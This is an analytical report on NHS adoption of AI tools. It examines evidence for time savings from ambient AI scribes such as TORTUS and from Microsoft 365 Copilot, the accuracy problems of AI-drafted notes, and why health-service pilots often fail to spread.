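Most of those closely involved in the study had reason to hope for a good result. Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London, led it and NHS England sponsored it, according to Health Innovation East Midlands, a regional NHS-backed body. All the clinicians used TORTUS, a product made by the British start-up Tortus AI. The company had worked with the hospital since 2023, and the report lists its chief executive among the collaborators. Shankar Sridharan, a member of the evaluation team, is also NHS England's national clinical lead for AI. The team did get outside help, including advice on the design from the Health Foundation.

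Between May 2024 and April 2025, observers sat in on appointments at three general or specialist hospitals, a community hospital and a GP surgery. They timed 104 clinicians, each for at least nine appointments without the tool and then at least nine with it. The clinicians were volunteers, and the researchers compared each one's appointments before and after, without a control group.

Four more sites used the tool without an observer timing each appointment. One of them was the same GP surgery, so the study's "nine sites" were eight different places. Clinicians used TORTUS in 17,452 consultations in all, but observers timed only 1,068 of these, about 6%. The main results compare those timed consultations with a similar number of ordinary appointments. Ten clinicians at the GP surgery used the tool in another 7,727 of the consultations.

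| Typical appointment | Without the tool | With the tool | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on direct care | 70.0% | 86.5% | Up 16.5 percentage points, or about 23.5% |
| Length | 18.4 minutes | 16.9 minutes | Down 1.5 minutes, or 8.2% |
| Direct care in minutes (approximate) | 12.9 | 14.6 | Up 1.7 minutes, or 13% |

The first two rows are the study's medians, and the third is their product. NHS England's "nearly a quarter more" refers to the share of the appointment. Because appointments also got shorter, the increase in minutes was smaller.

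They may have gained less still, because observers counted time as direct care only when the clinician was talking to or examining the patient and doing nothing else. The same conversation therefore counted as note-taking if the GP typed while listening, and as direct care if not. Patients' overall satisfaction, already high, didn't change significantly, though they may well prefer a doctor who looks at them. One patient wrote that it was "nice" to have the doctor's full attention.

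The cut in appointment length is also less certain than it looks. When the researchers averaged the change for each clinician, the cut was 5.9%, or about a minute, with a margin of error from 2.1% to 9.6%. In the hospital's earlier tests, consultations with actors playing patients were 26% shorter with the tool, but a small pilot with real families found no change.

The main timings exclude work clinicians did after the patient left. Many clinicians write their letters then, and they might also correct drafts then, so the full saving could be larger or smaller than 1.5 minutes. Every clinician also worked without the tool first, so they were more used to having an observer in the room by the time they used it.

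### St George's and the 9,000 extra consultations

The largest time savings came from the A&E department at St George's Hospital, where 24 clinicians used TORTUS with 4,664 patients. According to the Great Ormond Street report, the tool cut the time they spent on documentation from about 12 minutes per patient to six. They saw an average of 10.4 patients per shift, up from 9.1. Patients were ready to go home or move to a ward about 7% sooner after a clinician took on their case.

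NHS England's figure of 47 minutes saved per shift seems to come from multiplying about six minutes saved per patient by eight patients, rather than from timing whole shifts. The pilot lasted six months, according to TORTUS's *47 minutes back per shift. One more patient seen*, which works out at seven or eight recorded patients per clinician per week, fewer than a clinician would see in one shift. Some clinicians may have joined late or worked part-time, but if they used the tool with only a minority of their patients, it can't have saved 47 minutes in a typical shift.

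St George's had no comparison group, so better staffing or a change in the number of arrivals could explain some of the extra patients. The increase was statistically significant, which makes it unlikely to be due to chance but doesn't show that the tool caused it.

NHS England's claim of more than 9,000 extra A&E consultations a day is based on the time these 24 clinicians saved. Great Ormond Street commissioned York Health Economics Consortium to model what would happen if every A&E doctor in England saved as much. The consortium assumed that doctors could use 80% of the saved time to see more patients. Each would then see 0.84 more patients per shift, or 9,259 more across 11,055 full-time-equivalent doctors.

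That would be a daily total only if every A&E doctor in England worked every day of the year, but the same model assumes that each works 220 days. Its annual estimate is £659m of extra capacity. At £323.47 per attendance, that is about 2 million attendances a year, or 5,600 a day. The consortium seems to have treated a total per shift as a total per day, and NHS England repeated the figure.

| Assumption | Extra A&E patients a day |
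|---|---|
| Every doctor works every day and reuses 80% of the saved time | 9,259 |
| Each doctor works 220 days a year and reuses 80% | About 5,600 |
| Each doctor works 220 days a year and reuses 50% | About 3,500 |
| Each doctor works 220 days a year and reuses 25% | About 1,700 |

The 80% is on the high side, because a doctor with six spare minutes may still have to wait for a blood test or a free cubicle before seeing the next patient. At the London Ambulance Service, another of the study's sites, crews using TORTUS spent 41 minutes on scene with patients they took to hospital, down from 44, but they saw no more patients per shift. The tool seems to have worked better for clinicians who assess patients by phone. Those using it dealt with 2.3 patients an hour, compared with 2.0 for colleagues without it, though the few pilot users may have been faster anyway.

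The consortium warned that the results came from one hospital and might not apply elsewhere. NHS England left that warning out of its press release.

The national rollout starts with outpatient appointments, where the gain per patient looks much smaller. At 1.5 minutes saved per appointment, a doctor would have to see 11 or 12 patients to save enough time for one more, and the clinic would need to book that patient in advance. Faster letters could matter more. The time one clinician in the study took to finish a clinic's letters fell from about three weeks to a few days. But across the clinicians surveyed, the share of letters finished by the end of a clinic barely changed.

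### What better-controlled studies found

Researchers in the United States have tested similar tools more rigorously and generally found smaller savings. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to use Microsoft's DAX, a rival called Nabla, or no tool. The doctors had about 72,000 appointments over two months. Those using Nabla cut their documentation time by 41 seconds, while those without a tool cut theirs by 18 seconds, according to HealthDay's *Background AI scribe can help doctors during patient visits*. Nabla's own effect was therefore about 23 seconds, whereas a before-and-after study like Great Ormond Street's would have shown a saving of 41 seconds.

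*Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes*, a rapid review, covers a group of 3,442 doctors in which the time users spent on each note fell by 30 seconds. Non-users' time also fell, by 18 seconds, so the difference was 12 seconds per note.

A larger study by Rotenstein and colleagues was more encouraging. It followed 8,581 clinicians at five US institutions and compared the 1,809 who adopted the tools with those who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* reports that adopters spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments. This is a worthwhile saving, though the clinicians chose whether to use the tools.

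| Study | Compared with | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues, 238 doctors | Doctors assigned at random to work as usual | 23 seconds per note with Nabla |
| US group, 3,442 doctors | Non-users | 12 seconds per appointment |
| Five US institutions, 8,581 clinicians | Non-users | 16 minutes per eight scheduled hours |
| St George's A&E, 24 clinicians | The same department beforehand | 47 minutes per shift |

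Part of the gap between St George's and the American studies may be real. Staff at St George's spent 12 minutes on each note to begin with, while doctors in the group of 3,442 spent only about five, so they couldn't have saved six. Human notetakers, whom some American hospitals employ to sit in on consultations, cut documentation time by 36% at two emergency departments, according to *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*. A&E staff evidently have a lot of documentation time to save, although it would be surprising if software that needs checking did much better than a person.

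Low use also held down the American results. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), doctors in the UCLA trial used their tools in only 30% to 34% of appointments, and about 15% never used them at all. If all the time saved came from appointments where doctors used Nabla, they saved a little over a minute in each. In another study of 252 doctors, each 10-percentage-point increase in use went with about 30 seconds less documentation per scheduled hour. If that pattern held all the way to full use, a doctor who used the tool for every patient might save 40 minutes in an eight-hour day. It may not hold, because doctors probably use the tools most where they help most.

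Low use is still part of the result, because a trust that buys licences for everyone also pays for staff who never open the software. NHS England's estimate has to allow for those staff.

Clinicians are poor judges of how much time they save. In the study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but their impressions were unrelated to the measured change. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* found a similar gap at an American medical group. Most participants reported saving hours each week, but computer logs showed that the heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. NHS trusts should therefore measure time using computer logs or direct observation rather than surveys.

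*Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a systematic review, found a small average saving in documentation time. The margin of error ran from a large saving to an increase, so combining the studies doesn't settle whether the tools save time. According to the review, most of the research covers just two products, DAX and Abridge. Neither is the tool Great Ormond Street tested.

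### Less tiring work

There is stronger evidence that the tools make work feel easier than that they save a lot of time. In the UCLA trial, both tools significantly reduced doctors' scores for mental workload. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* covers two more randomised trials, one of which found less exhaustion and the other less burnout. The Great Ormond Street researchers also found a lower mental load, with the median score falling from 5.8 to 5.1 on their scale. Clinicians with dyslexia were especially enthusiastic. One said that with the tool, their brain no longer felt "torn in two" by assessing patients and writing notes at the same time.

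The effect on burnout is less clear. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* found that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. The American medical group that logged savings of 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout. In the systematic review, the average effect was beneficial, but the results varied so much that a hospital adopting the tools could see no benefit.

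Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the five-institution study, said in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time savings were unlikely to account fully for changes in burnout. A doctor who no longer has to remember everything until the end of a shift may be less tired even if the paperwork takes just as long.

Making the working day less tiring could be valuable to the NHS if it keeps experienced staff from leaving. But NHS England's forecast relies mostly on saved staff time, so a tool that mainly reduces tiredness would fall short of the forecast, even though it would be worth having.

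Some clinicians worried that managers would fill the time saved with more patients. A mental health clinician told the Great Ormond Street researchers that typing up a consultation was part of how they processed it.

### Invented facts, missing facts and unread drafts

Language models sometimes produce plausible statements with no basis in the conversation, called hallucinations. Clinicians in the Great Ormond Street evaluation described these as rare, but they included invented diagnoses and treatments attributed to the wrong person. One clinician who treated children found that the tool would "just pluck a number" for how many times a child had vomited, and a wrong number looks as precise as a correct one.

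Omissions seem to have been more common. The tool often left out negative findings, such as "no weight loss", so the next doctor to read the note can't tell whether the patient had no weight loss or nobody asked. Clinicians also reported missing family and social details, which the software seems to have filtered out as small talk. In mental health, it couldn't record how a patient looked or behaved unless the clinician described it aloud.

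Strong accents, background noise and conversations between more than two people caused problems for the tool. An earlier phase of the study found that it also had difficulty with non-Western names. Some clinicians praised how it coped with interpreters and translated speech into English, but another blamed missing information partly on patients' limited English. If these errors are more frequent for some groups of patients, their records will be less reliable than other people's, and an average accuracy figure would not show the difference.

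It is unclear how often the drafts were wrong. In the earlier phase, the researchers scored the quality of notes and letters but found no consistent improvement, and the scorers often disagreed. The researchers therefore dropped formal scoring from the main study and asked clinicians for their views. Clinicians were about as satisfied with the accuracy and completeness of notes with the tool as without it. The ambulance service did score its phone assessments, and the results were almost identical, at 98.5% with the tool and 98.2% without.

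Clinicians also make mistakes in the notes they write themselves, especially at the end of a night shift. Several clinicians said the tool had picked up details they had forgotten, such as a patient's medication. The tool could therefore prevent some errors while adding others, so a fair test would compare its notes with those written by tired doctors.

The main safeguard is the clinician's check of the draft note. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* describes a randomised trial in which the tools made clinically significant errors that doctors had to correct. Checking works only if clinicians keep doing it properly, and after 50 accurate notes in a row it is tempting to skim the next one. One clinician in the Great Ormond Street study feared that busy colleagues would "just cut and paste it over" and miss things. Another stopped taking their own notes once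 the first few drafts had proved accurate, which let them concentrate on the patient but left them with only their memory and the transcript to check later drafts against.

Careful checking also uses up the time the tool saves. Editing took a few clinicians so long that they went back to writing letters from scratch. A trust that sees unusually large time savings should therefore find out whether its staff are still reading the drafts. One way is to compare the transcript, the AI's draft and the final note for a sample of patients, as *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* did at a Melbourne hospital. This shows where an error began and whether the clinician caught it.

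### How trusts buy the tools

By December 2026, the national registry listed about 30 suppliers, according to Health Innovation Network's *What is a minute saved by AVT worth to the NHS?* (2026). A trust can choose one of them or use a notetaking tool that works inside its existing record system. Some decisions are regional; NHS England's Midlands region, for example, chose Heidi Healthcare as its only supplier in July (Robinson, *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care*, 2026).

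A single regional supplier should make it easier to negotiate a price and train staff. It also means much of the Midlands may use a product other than the one in the NHS's largest evaluation. *Ambient voice technology in health care* (Shand and Morris, 2026) warns against assuming that results from one product or setting apply to another. The tools also change quickly. Great Ormond Street's researchers had to lock each site to one version of TORTUS while they studied it, and the company was improving the product throughout the year.

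In October 2026 the Health Innovation Network, a group of regional bodies that help the NHS adopt new technology, launched a programme to help trusts choose suppliers, buy AI notetaking tools and evaluate them (Jary, 2026, *New programme to support meaningful adoption of ambient voice technology*). Health Innovation West Midlands' *Ambient Voice Technology (AVT)* says that the effects on cost and safety "are still not well understood". That is more cautious than the leaked national plan, which treated the productivity case as proven.

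### Where trusts already use them

Some trusts are well past the trial stage. Staff at Alder Hey Children's now produce almost 90% of outpatient letters with AI notetaking, according to Digital Health News' *NHS leaders call time on AI pilots and demand national scaling* (2026). That suggests much heavier use than in the UCLA trial, so Alder Hey would be a good place to measure how much time the tools save in routine use. Seven trusts in Cheshire and Merseyside were using the technology by June 2026. Great Ormond Street is introducing it across its outpatient clinics, according to its *Ambient voice technology AI scribe FAQs* for patients.

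Manchester University is also expanding its programme. Its chief executive, Mark Cubbon, said in NHS England's July announcement that trials had shown "real benefits" and let clinicians focus on patients, but he gave no figures.

Other trusts are still running pilots, even though Sridharan called for an end to them in June. In November, Healthcare Today's *Emergency clinicians in Leeds benefit from AI note-taking tool* (2026) reported that a pilot in the emergency department at Leeds Teaching Hospitals had helped free up clinicians' time. Evidence from a second A&E department is useful because so much of the national projection depends on St George's.

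Shand and Morris found that most evaluations measure the time saved but not what clinicians do with it. They found that in practice it often becomes "breathing space" instead of extra appointments. The Health Innovation Network advises trusts to decide before they start whether they want longer consultations, better records, less tired staff or more patients seen. A clinic that wants to see more patients, for example, has to add appointments to its schedule.

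The National Institute for Health and Care Research is funding an evaluation that will follow the tools at several NHS sites. Shand and Morris, who are working on it, plan to examine costs and the experiences of staff and patients, as well as time. Many trusts will have chosen a supplier before the results arrive, but could still use them when deciding whether to renew the contract.

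## What will Microsoft Copilot do for 500,000 staff, and does it save two days a month?

Microsoft 365 Copilot helps with the office work around patient care. It is built into Outlook, Teams, Word, Excel and PowerPoint, and staff type requests in ordinary English. A manager back from leave can ask it to summarise a chain of 40 emails and draft a reply. It can write up the minutes after a Teams meeting. In Excel, it can help an analyst compare this month's bed use with last month's.

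Copilot can also draw on work files and messages that the user has permission to open, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). This access is much of what the NHS is paying for, because its staff already have Copilot Chat, a free Microsoft chatbot that works outside the Office programs.

The national deal is for Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, so results from trials of AI notetaking tools don't apply to it. The name is confusing because Microsoft also sells a notetaking tool called Dragon Copilot. Manchester University trust has given Dragon Copilot to hundreds of clinicians and Microsoft 365 Copilot to about 1,500 staff, according to Digital Health's *NHSE to roll out Microsoft AI assistant to 505,000 NHS staff* (2026).

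In its guidance, NHS England makes staff responsible for checking what Copilot produces and forbids them to use it for diagnosis, treatment decisions or interpreting health data. This ban may be hard to follow. A medical secretary who drafts a letter to a patient is doing admin, but if Copilot shortens a consultant's notes for that letter, it selects which facts about the patient to keep.

The deal also includes Copilot Studio, which lets organisations build "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. Microsoft suggests using agents for complaints, freedom of information requests and helpdesk queries. NHS England can build some centrally so that trusts don't each have to build their own. Agents could save more time than email summaries, but the published results of the NHS trial don't mention agents.

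### The June 2026 deal

The 505,000 licences cover roughly a third of the NHS workforce in England. NHS England is dividing them between trusts by headcount but did not explain how a trust should choose between, say, a ward clerk and a consultant. The choice matters because a medical secretary may spend all day in Word and Outlook, while a ward nurse may open them for ten minutes a shift.

NHS England and Microsoft gave different timetables. NHS England's deadline was October 2026, while Microsoft announced a 12-month onboarding plan, with 200,000 users in the first six months. Counting from June, that means 200,000 people by December and the rest by mid-2027. Both could be right if NHS England meant handing out licences and Microsoft meant getting people to use them. In that case, meeting the October deadline would reveal little about how many staff use Copilot.

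More than 50,000 NHS staff were already using Copilot in October 2025. There does not appear to be a newer published count from NHS England, so it is unclear whether NHS England met its deadline.

NHS England did not disclose the price either. Page (2026) calculated in *NHS prescribes half a million Copilot licenses for its paperwork headache* that the deal would cost well over £100m a year at list price, but noted that large public bodies rarely pay that much. Constantin (2026) valued it at roughly £120m in *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*, or about £238 a licence. If the £120m covers one year, the NHS is paying about £20 per person per month. If it covers several years, the monthly price is much lower.

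### Where the 43 minutes came from

The case for the deal relies on the earlier trial with more than 30,000 staff. In October 2025, the government announced in *Major NHS AI trial delivers unprecedented time and cost savings* that Copilot could save an average of 43 minutes per person per day. The government did not explain how it had measured this or mention a comparison group. Staff estimated the savings themselves, according to Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025).

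Most of the 30,000 may not have contributed to the figure. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* describes a report by the consultancy Accenture, revealed by a freedom of information request and a story in the magazine Private Eye. The 43 minutes reportedly came from 86 case studies, or 69 according to another part of the report. Participating organisations had nominated these as successes. Accenture also sells Copilot rollouts, so it had an interest in a good result.

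This account is second-hand, and some details are uncertain. Office Watch treats each case study as one person, but some may describe whole teams. If the account is right, the 43 minutes is an average of success stories. It might be a fair guide to what Copilot can do for someone whose job suits it, but not to what an average member of staff would save.

The Accenture report is also said to contain two lower figures, 33 minutes a day and four hours a month (about 12 minutes per working day).

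The government's announcement also contained two inconsistent estimates. It said that a full rollout could save up to 400,000 hours a month, and it based its estimate of the money saved on 100,000 users. If each of those users saved 43 minutes a day, they would save about 1.5 million hours a month in total, nearly four times as much. A total of 400,000 hours would be only four hours a month each, the same as the lowest figure in the Accenture report.

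The 400,000 hours seem to come from multiplication rather than from timing anyone's work. The government expected Copilot to save 83,333 hours a month on notes from a million Teams meetings, which is exactly five minutes a meeting. It expected another 271,000 hours from summarising long email chains, which works out at about 95 seconds for each of the 10.3 million emails sent each month, including short ones that don't need a summary.

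By June 2026, NHS England was making a larger claim, that the trial had shown a full rollout could save millions of hours a month. Microsoft still put the potential saving at millions of hours a year.

### From 43 minutes a day to two days a month

Saving 43 minutes a day over a month of about 21 working days adds up to just over 15 hours, or two full-time NHS days of 7.5 hours each. Over a fortnight the saving is a little over seven hours, which explains why Microsoft promised "nearly a day's worth" every two weeks in its version of the announcement.

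The government converted 43 minutes a day into five weeks a year, which is right only for someone who works all 260 weekdays. After holidays and bank holidays, a full-time employee works about 220 days, so the saving is just over four weeks. Part-time staff would save less.

Even if the 43-minute figure were correct, most staff would save a few minutes after a meeting and a few more after an email, rather than getting two free days.

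### What staff can and can't judge about their own time

Asking people how much time a tool saves them is a poor way to measure it, because they have to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without the tool, which nobody observes. Someone who used to dread writing minutes may overestimate how long the task took, and may forget the time spent correcting Copilot's version. Doctors in the notetaking studies made similar mistakes. Asking people is still a sensible way to find out whether they like the tool, which tasks they use it for and whether they want to keep it.

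Survey results also depend on who answers. Volunteers tend to be keener on new technology than their colleagues, and people with strong opinions are more likely to fill in a survey. Some respondents also agree with whatever statement they are shown.

A comparison group helps with some of this. If users and non-users both report how long they spend on email, researchers can compare the two without asking anyone to imagine working without Copilot. But if the users volunteered, they may have been faster to begin with. Allocating licences at random deals with that problem, but people still remember time poorly, so someone has to watch them work or check computer logs.

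People's estimates of the time they save can also leave out the work that Copilot creates. For example, they may make a slide deck they didn't need because Copilot makes it so easy.

### What other government departments found

Four other evaluations of Copilot in British government reported smaller savings than the NHS trial. In the table, a month is 21 working days and a day is 7.5 hours.

| Trial | Reported saving per day | Days per month | Comparison |
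|---|---|---|---|
| NHS, more than 30,000 staff | 43 minutes | 2.0 | None reported |
| Government Digital Service, 20,000 civil servants | 26 minutes | 1.2 | None |
| Department for Work and Pensions, 3,549 staff | 19 minutes | 0.9 | Staff without licences |
| HM Revenue and Customs, 3,000 staff | About 12 minutes | 0.6 | Licences allocated at random |
| Department for Business and Trade, 1,000 staff | Small savings on most tasks | Not given | A few colleagues without licences |

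The Government Digital Service, which helps departments with technology, ran the largest of the four trials in late 2024. Its 26-minute figure is an average of participants' own estimates, so its method was no stronger than the NHS trial's, but it averaged them across a large group.

In *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, compared survey answers from 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users, adjusting for differences in job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. Users also rated their job satisfaction about half a point higher on a seven-point scale, and 90% thought Copilot saved them time.

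It is unclear whether the 19 minutes is the total saving or the average for each task. DWP describes it as an average across eight routine tasks, and the saving on searching for information alone was 26 minutes, which suggests it is the average for each task. But eight such savings would add up to about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe. DWP acknowledged weaknesses in its study, including the lack of any measurements from before the trial. It also tested Copilot only on head office staff, not Jobcentre staff, so its results are more relevant to NHS managers than to nurses.

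The trial at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, is probably the most useful comparison for the NHS. HMRC allocated 3,000 licences at random across different roles, according to Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*. Like HMRC, the NHS is giving Copilot to many people who never asked for it, so a trial of enthusiasts would be a poor guide. After HMRC adjusted for uneven use and for who had answered the survey, the reported saving was 2% to 3% of the working week, or about an hour. That figure is still self-reported, and tax officials probably spend more of the day at a computer than most clinicians do.

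On this evidence, an average saving of about half a day a month is more believable than two days. Some medical secretaries and managers may well save two days, while many clinicians may save almost nothing. Copilot may be able to do more now than the trials showed, because three of the four took place in late 2024 and early 2025 and the AI models have improved a great deal since then.

### The trial that looked for a gain in productivity

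The Department for Business and Trade tried hardest to find out whether the saved time had any benefit. It gave out 1,000 licences from October to December 2024, about 70% to volunteers and 30% to staff picked at random. Participants kept a diary for a week, recording each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken otherwise. If someone threw away Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss.

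Copilot saved a little time on most tasks, especially written ones, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer. The evaluators also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five without. Those using it made PowerPoint slides more than seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed correcting, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

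The diaries give another reason to doubt the 43 minutes. About 300 people recorded 1,424 uses of Copilot in a week, or just under five each. To save 43 minutes a day, each use would have to save about 45 minutes. People probably forgot to record some uses, and regular users may do much more with it today, but the gap is large.

The Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time savings had made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot had not noticed any improvement in those who had it. This doesn't prove that Copilot failed to raise productivity, because the evaluators did not measure the department's output and interviewed only six such colleagues, who could easily have missed a saving of ten minutes a day. The NHS hasn't shown that Copilot raises productivity either.

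The department found that neurodiverse staff, such as people with dyslexia or ADHD, were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other users. Non-native English speakers also described large benefits, though only in interviews. Both findings could matter in the NHS, which employs many people trained abroad. A trust with too few licences might reasonably offer them to these two groups first.

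### How much time Copilot has to save to pay for itself

Copilot could be worth buying even if it saves far less than two days a month. If the £120m covers one year and an hour of staff time costs £25, a £238 licence pays for itself by saving about nine and a half hours a year, or less than three minutes per working day. HMRC's 12 minutes a day would be more than four times that. However, the gain would be staff time, not cash, and the NHS also has to pay for training.

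The calculation depends on how many staff use their licences. If only a third of the 505,000 staff used Copilot, each user would have to save about eight minutes a day to cover the cost of all the licences.

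## Why do NHS AI pilots so often fail to spread?

Copilot went from a trial to a national deal in less than a year. Most AI tools the NHS tries never get that far. A hospital runs a pilot, reports good results and stops when the money runs out, and then another hospital runs much the same pilot. People in the health service call this "pilotitis". *Beyond the pilot phase* (Patil and Stavropoulou, 2026) defines it as the needless repetition of pilots that don't lead to wider use. That definition excludes pilots that end because the tool didn't work and pilots repeated to answer a new question.

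In 2026 some senior NHS figures publicly criticised repeated piloting. At NHS ConfedExpo, a conference in Manchester, Shankar Sridharan said on 10 June that it was "nuts" for trusts to keep piloting notetaking tools after the Great Ormond Street evaluation. Digital Health News reported that he asked, "How much evidence is enough?" He attributed some of the pilots to a fear of missing out. Helen Balsdon, NHS England's chief nursing information officer, asked when organisations stop piloting and start replicating what works. She had made the same argument in March, according to Digital Health's *Avoid unnecessary piloting of ‘excellent’ tech, says national CNIO* (2026).

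Sridharan helped run the evaluation he cited, which tested one product without a control group. Trusts therefore had better reasons to hesitate than he acknowledged.

Claire Fuller, NHS England's national medical director, told MPs in February that nobody knows how many pilots the NHS is running (Health and Social Care Committee, *NHS Pilots*, 2026). She said that no national body oversees local pilots, and that the word "pilot" covers everything from a new cancer test to a GP practice changing how patients order prescriptions. Kathy McLean, who chairs three integrated care boards, said people know locally when a pilot has failed. This local knowledge doesn't help a trust elsewhere that is about to try the same thing.

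### What happened to 11 AI companies

Patil and Stavropoulou studied what happens to AI companies after their pilot funding ends. Between July 2024 and February 2025, they interviewed 18 people from 11 companies that had won money from two national schemes. Most of the companies made diagnostic tools or software for running services.

Six of the companies received funding in 2020 to produce the evidence for a national rollout. None had a plan for one when interviewed. Two had given up on the UK, and three were still talking to the NHS but had no further funding. Patil and Stavropoulou don't account for the sixth. An operations director at one of the three said the company was "hanging in there" for national adoption and would be in "real trouble" without progress within six to nine months.

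This is a small study that gives only the companies' side. Patil and Stavropoulou recruited interviewees through personal contacts and LinkedIn, and they interviewed no NHS buyers. A company whose product disappointed has an obvious reason to blame the customer, and some of these tools may not have been worth buying. The pandemic also disrupted the earlier scheme. Even so, none out of six is a poor result for a scheme meant for national rollout, and people inside the NHS describe many of the same obstacles.

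### Funding that ends with the pilot

The MPs' hearing examined pilots that had the same funding problem, though they did not involve AI. NHS England set up seven units where people with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood condition, can get emergency care without going through A&E. Patients there get pain relief in about 15 minutes, while most A&E departments miss the 30-minute standard. John James of the Sickle Cell Society said the unit in Lewisham had saved about £800,000 in hospital stays and cost £600,000 to run. But the funding lasted two years, and the final evaluation was not due until late 2026. One nurse had a contract until March and did not know whether she would have a job after that.

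Another programme, HOPE(S), helps autistic people and people with learning disabilities out of long-term isolation in hospital. When its national funding ended in March 2025, its staff had to ask each integrated care board for money and held about 500 meetings. In the Midlands, seven of the 11 boards were interested at first. The number fell to four after the government announced its reorganisation of the NHS, and in the end one board paid for part of the programme.

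Short-term funding also makes pilots less useful. Josh Fenton-Glynn, an MP on the committee, described a three-year mental health pilot that seemed to spend its first year getting started and its third winding down, which left about a year of normal operation to learn from.

The AI companies had expected a way to get paid after the pilot, but it was not followed by a tariff (a set price the NHS would pay for each use). A manager at one of the companies told Patil and Stavropoulou that the company had been led to expect a tariff if the pilot succeeded.

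In the 10 Year Health Plan, ministers wanted NHS bodies to set aside 3% of their budgets for this kind of change, but Fuller told the MPs that this wasn't happening. In April she and Zubir Ahmed, a health minister, wrote to the committee that they had not made the 3% compulsory because some organisations could not afford it, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister Ahmed* (2026). They did agree to fund the sickle cell units until the evaluation's findings are available. Their caution about a compulsory share is understandable, because 3% of the £107.8bn that integrated care boards received in 2022-23 would be about £3.2bn, nearly as much as the £10bn programme spends in a year.

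The July 2026 programme is an improvement for the tools on NHS England's list, which get three years of funding instead of a grant that ends with the trial. Trusts still have to find the money for licences after March 2029, and a hospital that wants to try a tool that isn't listed is in the same position as before.

### Every trust buys for itself

Lord Drayson, a former science minister who has founded health technology companies, brought a blood glucose monitor for women with diabetes in pregnancy into the NHS. He told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee on 16 June that, ten years later, only half of the patients who need it can get it, because each trust ran its own procurement from the beginning. He no longer has a stake in the company behind the monitor.

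The AI companies had similar trouble. One took nearly a year to sign a contract with its first hospital. Another had to satisfy a separate patient data team at each of the five trusts it worked with. A product manager said the hospitals in the pilot had wanted to take part in research but could not buy the tool afterwards. When a national team helped one company, adding a new site took a few weeks instead of several months.

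Trusts are also wary of going first. A digital transformation director quoted in The King's Fund's *Implementation and scaling of AI in health and social care* said that most organisations would rather see what others do before spending £100,000 of their own. Waiting is sensible for each trust, but a tool won't spread far if nearly all of them wait.

Pritesh Mistry of The King's Fund told the Lords that wearable glucose monitors spread because NHS England required them, provided money and training, and tracked which areas were using them. Even without a national order, some trusts choose AI tools in groups, including ambulance trusts in Yorkshire and hospital trusts in Northamptonshire. One organisation in a group can run the pilot, and a joint board recommends the tool to the others if it works.

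NHS England has largely removed this obstacle for two of the three AI tools in the July programme, Copilot and the triage tool, by providing them nationally. It has done less for notetaking, where many trusts still have to choose a supplier and carry out their own checks. Ahmed said in a written answer to Parliament in April that a National HealthTech Access Programme would offer other products a clearer national route to funding.

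### Pilots that settle nothing

Ben Bridgewater, who chairs the Health Innovation Network, told the Lords that the methods used in many pilots are not rigorous enough. If a pilot's results are open to doubt, the next trust has a reason to run its own pilot.

Kath Checkland, a professor of health policy at the University of Manchester, gave MPs one reason why a weak pilot can mislead. If a hospital tries new software in the clinic that had the longest waits last month, waits there are likely to fall this month even if the software does nothing, because last month was probably unusually bad. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Comparing the clinic with similar ones that don't have the software would help show whether the software made a difference, but many pilots only compare results before and after it was introduced.

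Good evaluation costs money that small pilots don't have. Solomon Tesfaye, a diabetes specialist in Sheffield, combined eye, foot and kidney checks in a single visit, which replaced as many as six GP appointments. More than 85% of patients attended. His team did its own evaluation because it could not afford an outside one, and the service has not spread across the country.

Funders also change their minds about what they want to know. Checkland led the evaluation of the "vanguards", an earlier programme to join up local services. In the programme's second year, national leaders told the sites they would lose money unless they reduced emergency admissions, which many had never set out to do. One AI company said it had delivered everything in its agreement, then learned that the NHS wanted a randomised trial. That was a reasonable request, but the NHS should have made it before the pilot began.

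The opposite mistake is to expand a scheme before its results are known. Checkland said this happened with personal budgets in social care, and that it is much more common than an evaluation running out of money. The triage tool looks like another case, since NHS England set a national deadline for it before the Oxford and RAND Europe evaluation had finished. The July programme should reduce the number of repeated pilots, but it doesn't strengthen the evidence.

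### Money for software but not for people

Sridharan said at ConfedExpo that "we pay for the tech, but we don't pay for people." Mistry suggested to the Lords that a third of a technology budget should go on the technology and two-thirds on the changes around it, such as training staff, redesigning their work and connecting systems, though he called this a "wet finger in the air" figure. Bridgewater, who used to work for a global technology company, said the industry assumed £3 on such changes for every £1 on technology. By these rules of thumb, a trust that spends £1m on notetaking software should expect to spend another £2m or £3m to make it useful.

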